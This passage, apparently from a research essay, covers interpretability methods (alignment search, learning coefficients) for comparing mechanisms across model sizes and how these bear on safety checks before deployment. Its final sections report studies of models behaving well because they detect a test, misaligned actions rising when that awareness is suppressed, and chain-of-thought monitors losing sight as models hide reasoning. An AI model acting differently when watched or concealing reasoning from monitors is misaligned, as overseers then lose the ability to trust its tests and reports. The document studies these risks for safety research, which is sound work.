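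This part is rarely a set of whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation Q that gathers a quantity into a few dimensions. Researchers swap those dimensions and rotate back:

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh_target + DQh_source].

D keeps the chosen dimensions and sets the rest to zero, while I − D does the opposite. Training adjusts only Q, and the network stays frozen.

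Researchers can compare a small and a large model by running this search on both with the same algorithm. If both pass, the algorithm fits both at that level of description. But researchers have to propose the algorithm first, and even if both models pass, another algorithm might fit only one of them.

### Swapping activations between models

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends the method to swaps between models. Each model gets its own rotation, multiplied by a single scaling factor, and the swap puts part of A's activations into B:

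h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + DQ_A h_A].

The method handles models of different widths by padding or trimming the selected dimensions. In the simplest version, the researcher doesn't name any quantity. Training optimizes for a set of dimensions that makes the receiving model continue as the source model would have. Training includes swaps between the models in both directions and within each model, and the reported score is the accuracy in the worst direction.

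Model Alignment Search is stricter than stitching. A stitch replaces all of the receiver's activations and may draw on directions that the sender doesn't use for the task. Model Alignment Search replaces only some of them, and the swapped part has to work with the receiver's remaining activations. Grant compared the two methods on small recurrent networks that read between 1 and 20 symbols and then produce the same number of responses. Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour, while stitching was almost perfect with only two. This is further evidence that stitching can succeed too easily, as Smith and colleagues found with noise.

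The method also detected a known difference in mechanism. The recurrent networks keep a running count, while a two-layer transformer trained on the same task recalculates the number at every step. Both are more than 99.99% accurate. Their hidden states had fairly high CKA and RSA similarity scores, but swaps between them mostly failed. The networks also differ in architecture, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform on a small and a large transformer.

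In a third experiment, recurrent networks had to give the count itself, its remainder after division by 4, or the nearest multiple of 3. The search found a single number inside each kind of network, but swapping that number between kinds worked less well. Grant concludes that the networks encode numbers differently depending on the task. However, the encoding can differ without a change in mechanism. Uneven duplication of neurons, which lowers CKA, also prevents a rotation with a single scaling factor from matching every quantity exactly, so swaps might fail even when the mechanism has only been rescaled.

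The simplest version can also miss a change. Of the two networks with identical colour and shape features, one outputs colour and the other outputs shape. The search can align the first network's colour feature with the second's shape feature. Every swap then makes the receiver give the source network's answer, so accuracy is perfect even for images in which colour and shape disagree. To catch this, researchers must name the quantity to swap, such as colour, and use it to define the right answer.

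Grant also applied the method to language models with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on either toxic or harmless text. The models trained on toxic text matched one another better than they matched the harmless ones, while the harmless models matched both groups about equally. Since the two groups produce different text, the experiment doesn't test whether the method finds different mechanisms behind the same outputs.

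Cross-model activation patching, which Prakash and colleagues used in 2024, is simpler because it copies activations from one model straight into the same place in another, without a map. That makes sense for a model and a fine-tuned version of it, because they have the same width and their neurons still largely correspond. It can't compare Pythia-160M with Pythia-2.8B, whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. Even between two models of equal width, patching may fail only because separate training runs arranged the same quantities differently.

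### Maps that fit any algorithm

The results of any method that learns a map depend on how flexible that map is. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions and with no limit on the map's flexibility, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

Two of these assumptions matter most. The first is that different inputs always give different activations, so a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activations, calculate any quantity the algorithm needs, and place it in the dimensions to be swapped. The second is that in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output. After a swap, the reverse map can therefore produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires, and the network passes the test even though the map carried out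 the algorithm.

To check whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks on a numerical version of the task with two pairs. With linear maps, interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that this layer no longer holds the results for each pair in a usable form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. A flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

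They then tested the indirect object task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. Only the 160M and 410M models had learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the fit was perfect for untrained models. Someone who relied on these maps could conclude that a 70M and a 410M model share an algorithm that the 70M model doesn't have.

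However, one proposed algorithm for the pairs task copies the first item before calculating the answer, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it.

### Limiting the maps

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply. In Pythia-410M, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Model Alignment Search is stricter, allowing only rotations and a scaling factor.

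Comparing models with linear maps is reasonable only if the models encode the relevant quantities linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, but describes small recurrent networks that do so when they repeat a sequence of symbols. If a larger model changed from a linear to a non-linear encoding, linear maps would fail even though the quantities and operations were the same, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the algorithm had changed.

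Linear maps can also be too flexible. In Sutter and colleagues' tests, their interchange accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features to imitate a proposed quantity. One such map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations avoid some of these errors but fail on tasks that need a more flexible map.

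Testing the map on new material is a better safeguard than relying on linearity alone. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low, so the map did not provide a general way to read the order of the names. Splitting the data at random wouldn't have revealed this, because the same names would have appeared in both parts. Researchers comparing a small and a large model should likewise hold out names or sentence types and, as with stitching, repeat the search on untrained copies.

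## Learning coefficients and developmental stages

The tools described so far compare the activations or components of two models. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, describes how the loss behaves around one model's parameters, so researchers can estimate it without mapping one model onto another or proposing an algorithm that the model implements. It comes from singular learning theory, the statistics of models in which many parameter settings produce the same function.

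*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout training and divides training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levels off. If a small and a large model went through the same stages in the same order, this would be some evidence that they build the same mechanism.

### The volume of nearby solutions

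Suppose training has reached parameters w* where the loss is at a local minimum. Now let the loss rise by up to ε, and measure the volume V(ε) of all nearby parameters that stay within this limit. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (The full formula can also contain a logarithmic factor.) Halving the permitted rise in loss therefore divides the volume by 2^λ.

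With one parameter and a loss of w², the permitted values form an interval from −√ε to √ε. Its length is 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the LLC. With two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the permitted region is a disc of area πε, so the LLC is 1. Each further independent quadratic direction adds 1/2.

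Making the loss steeper by a constant factor does not change the LLC. If the loss is 100w², the permitted length is a tenth of what it is for w², but it shrinks at the same rate, so the LLC is still 1/2. The LLC is more like a count of the parameters that affect the loss, with each adding at most 1/2.

Very different loss landscapes can have the same LLC. Hoogland and colleagues give the example of w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along two lines, and (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which is zero at the origin but nowhere else nearby. Both have an LLC of 1/4 at the origin. Two networks with equal LLCs can therefore use different algorithms, and a researcher who took equal LLCs to mean the same mechanism would miss the change.

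### Why raw values don't compare across sizes

Each parameter direction can add at most 1/2 to the local learning coefficient (LLC), so larger models can have higher LLCs. If the loss rose quadratically along every direction outside the embeddings, the LLC would be 9.5 million for Pythia-70M and 151 million for Pythia-410M. Real values should be far lower, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

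Even an exact copy of a mechanism can change the LLC. Take a network with one neuron that computes a · tanh(bx), where the correct values of a and b are both 1. Small errors in a and b raise the loss quadratically and can't cancel each other, so the LLC is 1. Now replace the neuron with two copies that each have half the outgoing weight. The new network computes the same function with four parameters, which can vary in four independent ways:

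- Changing the total outgoing weight raises the loss quadratically and adds 1/2.
- Changing the average incoming weight also adds 1/2.
- Moving the two incoming weights apart by equal amounts causes errors that almost cancel. The remaining error grows with the square of the change, so the loss grows with its fourth power, which adds 1/4.
- Moving outgoing weight from one copy to the other has no effect and adds nothing.

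The local learning coefficient (LLC) rises from 1 to 5/4 although the mechanism has only been rescaled. Dividing by the number of parameters doesn't help, because the value per parameter falls from 1/2 to 5/16. Treating either difference as a changed mechanism would be a false alarm. Comparisons between networks of different sizes therefore have to use the shape of the LLC curve during training instead of its height.

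### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues use an estimator that Lau and colleagues developed, which perturbs the parameters and records how much the loss rises:

estimated LLC = nβ · (average loss of the perturbed parameters − loss at w*).

The perturbed parameters w are random samples with probability proportional to

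exp(−nβ · loss(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²).

Here n is the number of data samples, β is the inverse temperature and γ is the localisation strength. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the sampler easily finds low-loss parameters, so the estimate is low. For a loss of w² and no localisation (γ = 0), the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives the correct LLC of 1/2.

The samples come from a procedure called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the parameters towards lower loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. A series of such steps is a chain. The user has to choose four settings:

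- **Step size.** If it is too small, the estimate won't settle before the chain ends. If it is too large, the estimate can grow without limit.
- **Inverse temperature.** This sets how strongly the loss restrains the sampler. The theory recommends β = 1/ln n, but Hoogland and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature (a lower β), because the recommended value requires very small steps and long chains when n is large.
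- **Localisation strength.** If the pull towards w* is too weak, a chain can escape to a better solution elsewhere.
- **Chains.** More and longer chains reduce noise but take more computation. Hoogland and colleagues used 20 chains of 200 steps for their main language model, and 10 chains of 5,000 steps for a smaller regression model.

Localisation also distorts the estimate. For a loss of a · w², the formula gives

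(1/2) · a·nβ / (a·nβ + γ/2),

which depends on the steepness a, unlike the true LLC. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to about 21.7 for their language models. They report a γ of 300 for a one-layer model and 100 for a two-layer model, though their table lists 200 for the latter. With a = 1 and the two values in their text, the same quadratic direction would add 0.06 to the estimate for the one-layer model and 0.15 for the two-layer model, when the true value is 0.5. Different settings can therefore create a difference between model sizes.

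Weak localisation causes trouble when a checkpoint isn't at a minimum, which is the usual case during training. Suppose the loss is still falling in one direction with slope g. The sampler then drifts downhill, and this drift adds

−(nβ·g)²/γ

to the estimate. With nβ = 21.7, g = 1 and γ = 100, that is about −4.7, although a true LLC can't be negative. Raising γ makes the error smaller but increases the distortion from steepness. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training once γ was large enough, and they describe the reason as an open theoretical problem.

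Researchers can check the estimator on networks whose exact LLC is known. *From Global to Local* (2025) presents a benchmark of networks for which a formula gives the exact LLC, but for one class of parameters, the exact calculation becomes the main obstacle to testing larger networks. The exact LLC isn't available for an ordinary transformer, so in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) don't vouch for the values they estimate in transformers, though they expect the order of the values to be right.

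Computation also limits the method. Estimating the LLC at all checkpoints of the two-layer language model, which has about 3 million parameters, took around 200 hours on a high-end graphics card. Hoogland and colleagues found that computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, Pythia-410M, which has 302 million parameters outside the embeddings, would take about 20,000 hours. Using fewer chains would make this much faster, since the team needed only about two hours per run when it repeated the experiment with fewer chains on Google's specialised chips.

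### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and a regression model with about 50,000 parameters. The regression model received a series of number pairs (x, y) related by a hidden linear rule and had to predict y for a new x. This is a simple form of in-context learning.

The team smoothed each LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope came close to zero. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure during each stage.

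| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one. |
| Language | 900–6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three or four tokens. |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token formed. |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved. |
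| Language | after 17,000 | The team found no significant change. |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | The model learned to predict about zero for every input, the best guess without using the examples. |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the examples. |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Its predictions got worse for unusually large inputs, and many weights in the last rescaling step went to zero. |
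| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The loss of weights spread to earlier layers. |
| Regression | after 320,000 | The team found no significant change. |

The match is closer at some boundaries than at others. The language model's predictions came closest to two-token statistics at about step 900, and removing the position information began to hurt its performance at about the same time. However, the heads that later formed the induction circuit had already started to work together between steps 900 and 6,500, before the circuit's own stage. Stage boundaries therefore don't reliably show when a mechanism begins to form.

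The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the scale used for training time and how flat the curve must be to count as level. With these choices fixed, the language model went through the first four stages with all five seeds, but with three of them it had two extra subdivisions late in training. The regression model had the same five stages with every seed. A late stage that appears in a large language model but not in a small one may therefore be due only to the seed.

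The LLC fell during the third stage of the language model and during the third and fourth stages of the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues don't know exactly why. In the regression model, part of the explanation may be that some weights went to zero, because the parameters they multiply then stop affecting the loss. The model's answer then depends on a few dimensions of the residual stream instead of many.

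The regression model kept improving on typical inputs during this fall, so it may have computed the same quantities with fewer components. If so, the mechanism was rescaled, and a researcher who treated the new stage as a new algorithm would raise a false alarm. This is uncertain because the model's predictions for large inputs got worse, which a change in its operations could also explain.

### Two solutions to in-context regression

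In a related experiment, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) gave two-layer transformers the same kind of regression problem, but drew the hidden rules from a fixed set of M possibilities (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*). A model can handle this problem with either of two known algorithms.

The general solution is ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples while penalising large slopes, and works for any rule. The memorising solution averages the M known rules, giving the most weight to those that fit the examples best. It is more accurate than ridge regression on the known rules but less accurate on new ones.

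For instance, suppose x is a single number and the only known slopes are 1 and −1. At the noise level Carroll and colleagues used, the memorising solution estimates a slope of 0.999 from the example x = 1, y = 0.5, while ridge regression estimates 0.44. The memorising solution is nearly perfect if the true slope is 1, but ridge regression is much closer if the true slope is a new one, 0.5.

After 150,000 training steps, models trained with up to 128 rules behaved like the memorising solution, and those with 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. Models with 182 or 256 rules ended in between. Models with 16 to 128 rules first moved towards ridge regression and then turned towards memorising. Their predictions for new rules were best after about 2,600 steps with 16 rules and 14,700 with 128. The same model can therefore follow different algorithms at early and late checkpoints.

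Carroll and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, the solution preferred after n samples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n · loss + LLC · ln n.

If the memorising solution has a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 10 higher, Bayesian inference favours the general solution up to about 9,100 samples. Beyond that, the memorising solution's lower loss outweighs its extra complexity. Carroll and colleagues stress that ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference and claim only that the two resemble each other. One mismatch is that the formula predicts an eventual switch for any number of rules, but models trained on many rules never switched away from ridge regression.

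The LLC estimates partly support the explanation. The LLC of the finished memorising models rose with the number of rules, and overtook that of ridge regression at around the number of rules where models began to visit the general solution first. However, it stopped rising above 32 rules, which Carroll and colleagues hadn't expected. Some estimates also hadn't settled when sampling ended, most clearly those for finished models with few rules, which are used to estimate the LLC of the memorising solution.

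At the crossing, where the two LLCs are equal, a researcher who compared only those values would miss the difference between a model that memorises rules and one that doesn't.

Tracking the LLC during training doesn't always reveal a change of algorithm either. For some models with relatively few rules, the curve had a spike around the time they moved away from ridge regression. With more rules, the spike was weak or absent, even though the models' behaviour still shifted towards memorising. Their switch happened close to a fall in the LLC that occurred in every model late in training, and this fall may have hidden the switch.

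Carroll and colleagues identified both solutions from the models' predictions. They note that the transformers may not perform either calculation faithfully for every input, so the labels are more reliable as descriptions of behaviour than of internal mechanism.

### The coefficient of a single head

A whole-model LLC combines changes in many components, so a rise in one can hide a fall in another. Wang and colleagues address this with a refined LLC, which they estimate by perturbing only one component's weights. They applied it to each attention head in the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied.

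The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. Grouping the curves by shape alone produced groups that matched the heads' functions at the end of training. Previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that memorise common token sequences had distinctive curves. In the second layer, heads with higher values tended to memorise more sequences, while those with lower values followed simple rules such as matching brackets.

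Researchers can also refine the LLC by changing the data on which they measure the loss. The model's two induction heads had almost equal values on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that the head had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablating each head in turn supported the prediction, because the tokens whose predictions worsened most without this head more often involved punctuation and special characters. This is stronger evidence than a match between a curve and events already known, because the LLC indicated a difference that ablation then confirmed.

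In another test, the data came from the predictions of a one-layer model, so the refined LLC measured how much each head in the two-layer model depends on patterns that a smaller model can already predict. These values stayed close to those for ordinary text early in training but began to diverge around step 6,500, when previous-token heads were forming. Wang and colleagues interpreted the divergence as a relative loss of information about simple patterns, and used it to find a circuit in which heads in both layers work together to predict longer sequences. The same procedure could show when a large model starts to learn patterns that a small one has not, though it would not establish that they handle the shared patterns in the same way.

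Refining the LLC doesn't make raw values comparable across model sizes. A head in Pythia-70M has about 131,000 weights and one in Pythia-410M has about 262,000, so the larger head has twice as many directions that can raise the LLC. The shapes of the LLC curves are a better basis for comparison, but Wang and colleagues studied models of only one size, so we can't assume that a given shape corresponds to the same function at another size.

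### Comparing stages between sizes

The most direct comparison is between the one-layer and two-layer language models that Hoogland and colleagues trained. Their early development was very similar on three measures. At step 900, both came closest to simple two-token statistics, started to benefit from position information and suddenly improved on common sequences.

The LLC stages, however, didn't match between the two models. Step 900 was the first boundary in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model, because the one-layer model's LLC dropped between steps 400 and 900. The team did not closely investigate this drop. Pairing the two models' second stages would compare different events and raise a false alarm. It is safer to pair stages by what forms in them, and to use the LLC to decide which parts of training to examine.

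Comparing the order of stages avoids some timing problems, such as the different learning rates in Pythia. But a shared order can be weak evidence. An induction head uses information from a previous-token head, so any model that builds this circuit is likely to form previous-token heads first. Agreement is more informative when the order could easily have been different, or when both models briefly adopt the same unnecessary solution, as the regression models did with ridge regression.

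Carroll and colleagues repeated their experiment on three smaller transformers, with one or four heads per layer and widths of 128 or 256. The main model had four heads per layer and a width of 512. With an intermediate number of rules, all four designs passed through the general solution, ridge regression, before memorising. Larger models memorised up to a slightly higher number of rules, so for some sets of rules a small model might learn ridge regression while a large one memorises.

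Such a pair would be a good test of whether scale changes a mechanism. When the set of rules is large, the two solutions have similar losses on rules from that set, so ordinary test scores would barely separate them, but testing them on new rules would reveal the difference. The result is tentative because the shift was slight, and ruling out chance would require a seed baseline for each size.

All these models are tiny by current standards. Outside the language experiments, the largest has fewer than 3 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual. Barez and colleagues describe a related difficulty: many heads can change smoothly while their combined effect looks abrupt. So a stage boundary in a large model may not be caused by any single component, even if the same mechanism forms as in a small model.

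Barez and colleagues also point out that most evidence for the LLC is retrospective. Researchers train a model, find the stage boundaries and then match them to known events. According to their survey, nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens. Matches are easier to find in retrospect because the stages cover all of training, so any change must fall within one of them.

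A prospective test could begin by training a small model from several random seeds and recording which structures form near each LLC boundary. Researchers would then predict which structures should form near the corresponding boundaries in a larger model, and how close to each boundary in training time they must form. They would fix the sampler settings in advance and estimate the larger model's LLC curve before examining its heads. If the predictions failed but ablation found the same circuit in both models, the stages would be a poor guide to whether the mechanism had changed.

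## Comparing mechanisms before deploying a larger model

When an AI company has trained a larger language model, it already knows a lot about how the previous one behaves and which safeguards work on it. How much of that knowledge still applies depends partly on whether the larger model works the same way internally.

### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a model, observes what goes wrong, corrects the faults and applies the lessons to the next model. According to its 2025 web page *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a person) to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the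 next one safe is to "learn from the current system".

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. These failures had not appeared in existing tests. Staff paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. Then they restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers also need close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back a release.

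Some researchers outside OpenAI agree. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that developers can "evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". The same article quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can fail many times and still recover, because new models need so much capital that no single one will gain a decisive advantage.

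Neither man claims that behaviour has improved at every step. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists worrying signs in early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, such as deception by OpenAI's o1, but thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. Boaz Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) makes a similar assessment. More capable models also score better on several measures of alignment, but not by enough for the higher stakes.

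### Which lessons depend on the mechanism

Many of these lessons apply even if the two models use different mechanisms. A sandbox without network access, a filter on the model's answers and a rule that limits access to trusted users all act on what the model does, however it computes its answers. A test based on an old failure is useful if the new model fails in similar situations, whatever mechanism causes the failure.

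Some safeguards rely on particular quantities that a model computes on the way to its answer. Examples are a classifier for detecting deception from the activations, a steering vector that suppresses an unwanted tendency, and a prediction, based on a known circuit, of how the model will handle unfamiliar inputs. If a larger model reaches the same answers through different quantities, these safeguards can fail while ordinary test scores stay the same.

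Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest example from a developer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can check those steps for signs of bad intentions. This works only if the important reasoning happens in the written text. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", partly because models have become much smarter even without writing out their reasoning. If a new model solves in its activations what the old one solved in writing, their answers may match, but the monitor has less reasoning to check.

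Pachocki gives two reasons for the decline besides a change of mechanism. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they increasingly mix that reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, which may teach the models to hide things.

### The critics and the replies

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known case against relying on lessons from weaker systems. He argues that a more intelligent system will probably have new "internal choices and modes" as well as new options in the outside world, so problems may be absent in weaker systems or return after a first patch. He accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems. But because they can't learn from an error that kills everyone, he argues that the lessons must already hold for the first model capable of such an error.

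One problem he considers is a model that deliberately changes its behaviour to look more aligned. If this problem appears about midway through the full list, around half of the others will first appear later, when good behaviour is no longer reliable evidence. The estimate of half comes from his assumption about the order, not from any measurement. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* also argues that testing a system and watching its behaviour won't reveal a problem if the system behaves well in order to deceive.

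MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) adds that being able to predict progress doesn't make it safer if the predicted change is drastic. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that safety guarantees based on an incomplete understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly as models scale.

These arguments show that a safeguard could fail because a larger model lacks the mechanism the safeguard relied on. They don't include a documented case of such a failure, although Yin and Steinhardt's results on in-context learning suggest that a mechanism can change with model size.

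Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that developers test each new model before and after release and correct the problems they find, rather than assuming that old safeguards still work. OpenAI's long-horizon model supports this reply, because a limited release revealed failures that the tests had missed. But those failures were visible actions, and staff could pause access before serious harm occurred.

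The reply is weaker if a model's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested. A model can refuse a harmful request because the request is harmful or because it looks like a test. Both kinds of model pass the same tests, even new ones, so researchers have to look inside a model to tell which kind it is.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried to do this for a model it released in 2025 and published the results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety that accompanied the release. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of a snapshot from the model's later training, then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. They could use the same autoencoder for both because they were versions of one model, and they checked that it reconstructed other snapshots equally well.

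Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity increased most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. One of them, labelled "fake or suspicious content", had the largest increase on a set of artificial temptations. For that set, the team measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't explain the increase.

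To find out whether these features affected behaviour, the team suppressed them, along with other vectors related to fiction or testing, by steering in the opposite direction. Without steering, the model said in over 80% of 100 scenarios that it might be in a test, and it never took a misaligned action. Suppressing some of the vectors raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8–9%, though for most the rate was 0% or between 1% and 5%. Suppressing ten random features of the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so a strong disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the result.

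The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering. In a second set of scenarios, about sabotaging research, suppression raised the new model's rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a third, about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that the good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness and partly on other improvements. This conclusion is plausible, but some vectors may have combined awareness with ethical considerations, and steering may have impaired the model's reasoning.

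The direct comparison with Sonnet 4 used only the outputs. For each possible next token, the team calculated

amplified logit = new logit + α · (new logit − old logit),

where the old logit comes from Sonnet 4. If a token's logit is 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, setting α to 1 gives 3. This exaggerates whatever distinguishes the new model, which can make rare behaviour easier to find. The amplified model mentioned being tested more often and often earlier. That is evidence of a difference between the two models' behaviour, but the method can't reveal whether their mechanisms differ.

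Anthropic recommends making internal audits a standard part of safety testing before release. One of its later system cards has sections on unsupervised model diffing (comparing models without choosing in advance what to look for), monitoring particular features, and suppressing evaluation awareness.

The web summary *White-Box Interpretability* describes the internal analyses in the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. In about 6.5% of safety-audit turns, explanations generated from the model's activations indicated that it took the scenario for a test without saying so. The sparse autoencoder analyses used various early versions of the model. Like the snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, these versions can help show what training changed, but not whether a mechanism survived an increase in size.

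### Following one signal across model sizes

Two studies measured evaluation awareness in models of many sizes and found conflicting trends. Both built a simple probe by taking the average activations on prompts labelled as evaluation and subtracting the average on prompts labelled as deployment. They then measured how far the activations on other prompts pointed along the resulting direction. The probe's performance is given as AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

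*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that the distance between AUROC and 0.5 at each model's best layer follows a power law in model size. Under such a law, multiplying the size by a fixed factor always multiplies the distance by another fixed factor. The study covered 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The paper suggests that the law could forecast evaluation awareness in larger models.

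The evidence for that is weak. The paper reports neither the exponent nor how well the curve fits. It names only ten models from the four families, so the total of 15 may include the Qwen models that it left out of the main analysis. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because its results looked anomalous, and linked this to possible exposure to test data. But Qwen's scores also didn't rise with size, so leaving it out makes the trend look more general than it is.

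Manek (2026) included Qwen in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* and found no signs that the models had memorised the test. The table shows the best AUROC, the relative depth at which it occurred, and the model's accuracy when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth | Accuracy when asked |
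|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
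| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

The scores fall steadily in Gemma 2, so a developer who relied on the power law would have expected the wrong change there. In Qwen, the scores have no consistent direction. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of these scores is about 0.025. Sampling error would not explain the drop between Qwen 3B and 7B, but it could explain the difference between 14B and 32B. Each size also has only one model, so some of the variation may come from the random seed.

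Manek's main finding is that the best layer for probing moves from late to early as models grow. He suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, but cautions that a probe shows which information can be recovered, not whether the model uses it.

The 14B result suggests a simpler explanation. That model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1. Manek recorded activations just before each layer's attention heads. In layer 1 these are the embeddings, before any token has received information from another. He built the probe from the token that gives the answer, such as A or B, so its direction in layer 1 can only reflect the difference between the embeddings of those answers. An AUROC of 0.754 there can't come from the model recognizing that it is being tested. More likely, the two kinds of prompt use different words, and the probe happens to pick up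 part of that difference.

The apparent move to early layers is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism changed. Anthropic suppressed the direction in Sonnet 4.5. Doing the same in both a small and a large model, and comparing the effects on their behaviour, would provide stronger evidence.

### What a warning procedure would involve

A developer could turn such comparisons into a warning procedure with four steps:

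1. List the behaviours that matter for safety, the safeguards for each, and the internal quantities those safeguards rely on.
2. Compare those quantities in the new model and the previous one, including on inputs where the candidate mechanisms give different answers.
3. Set a threshold for a warning before seeing the results.
4. Decide in advance what happens if the difference exceeds the threshold.

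A list of things to check can't include behaviour nobody has thought of. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend model diffing partly for this reason, and suggest that it might have revealed the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release. That is speculation, but when they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they did find a mechanism worth adding to such a list, a feature that controls whether GPT-OSS refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

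The threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose the model takes no misaligned actions in 100 ordinary scenarios and three in 100 scenarios where researchers suppress a vector. If suppression had no effect, all three would still occur under suppression about one time in eight. Researchers who try many vectors will see such results often, so they need a higher threshold or a new set of scenarios to confirm the finding. A seed baseline is harder to get, because training several copies of a very large model would be extremely expensive.

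The developer could respond by revalidating the affected safeguards and limiting access until they pass. Safeguards that act on outputs can provide protection in the meantime. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that the company would then significantly change its plans. A developer using a procedure like this one would say beforehand which internal findings count towards such a shift.

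### How often a warning would be right

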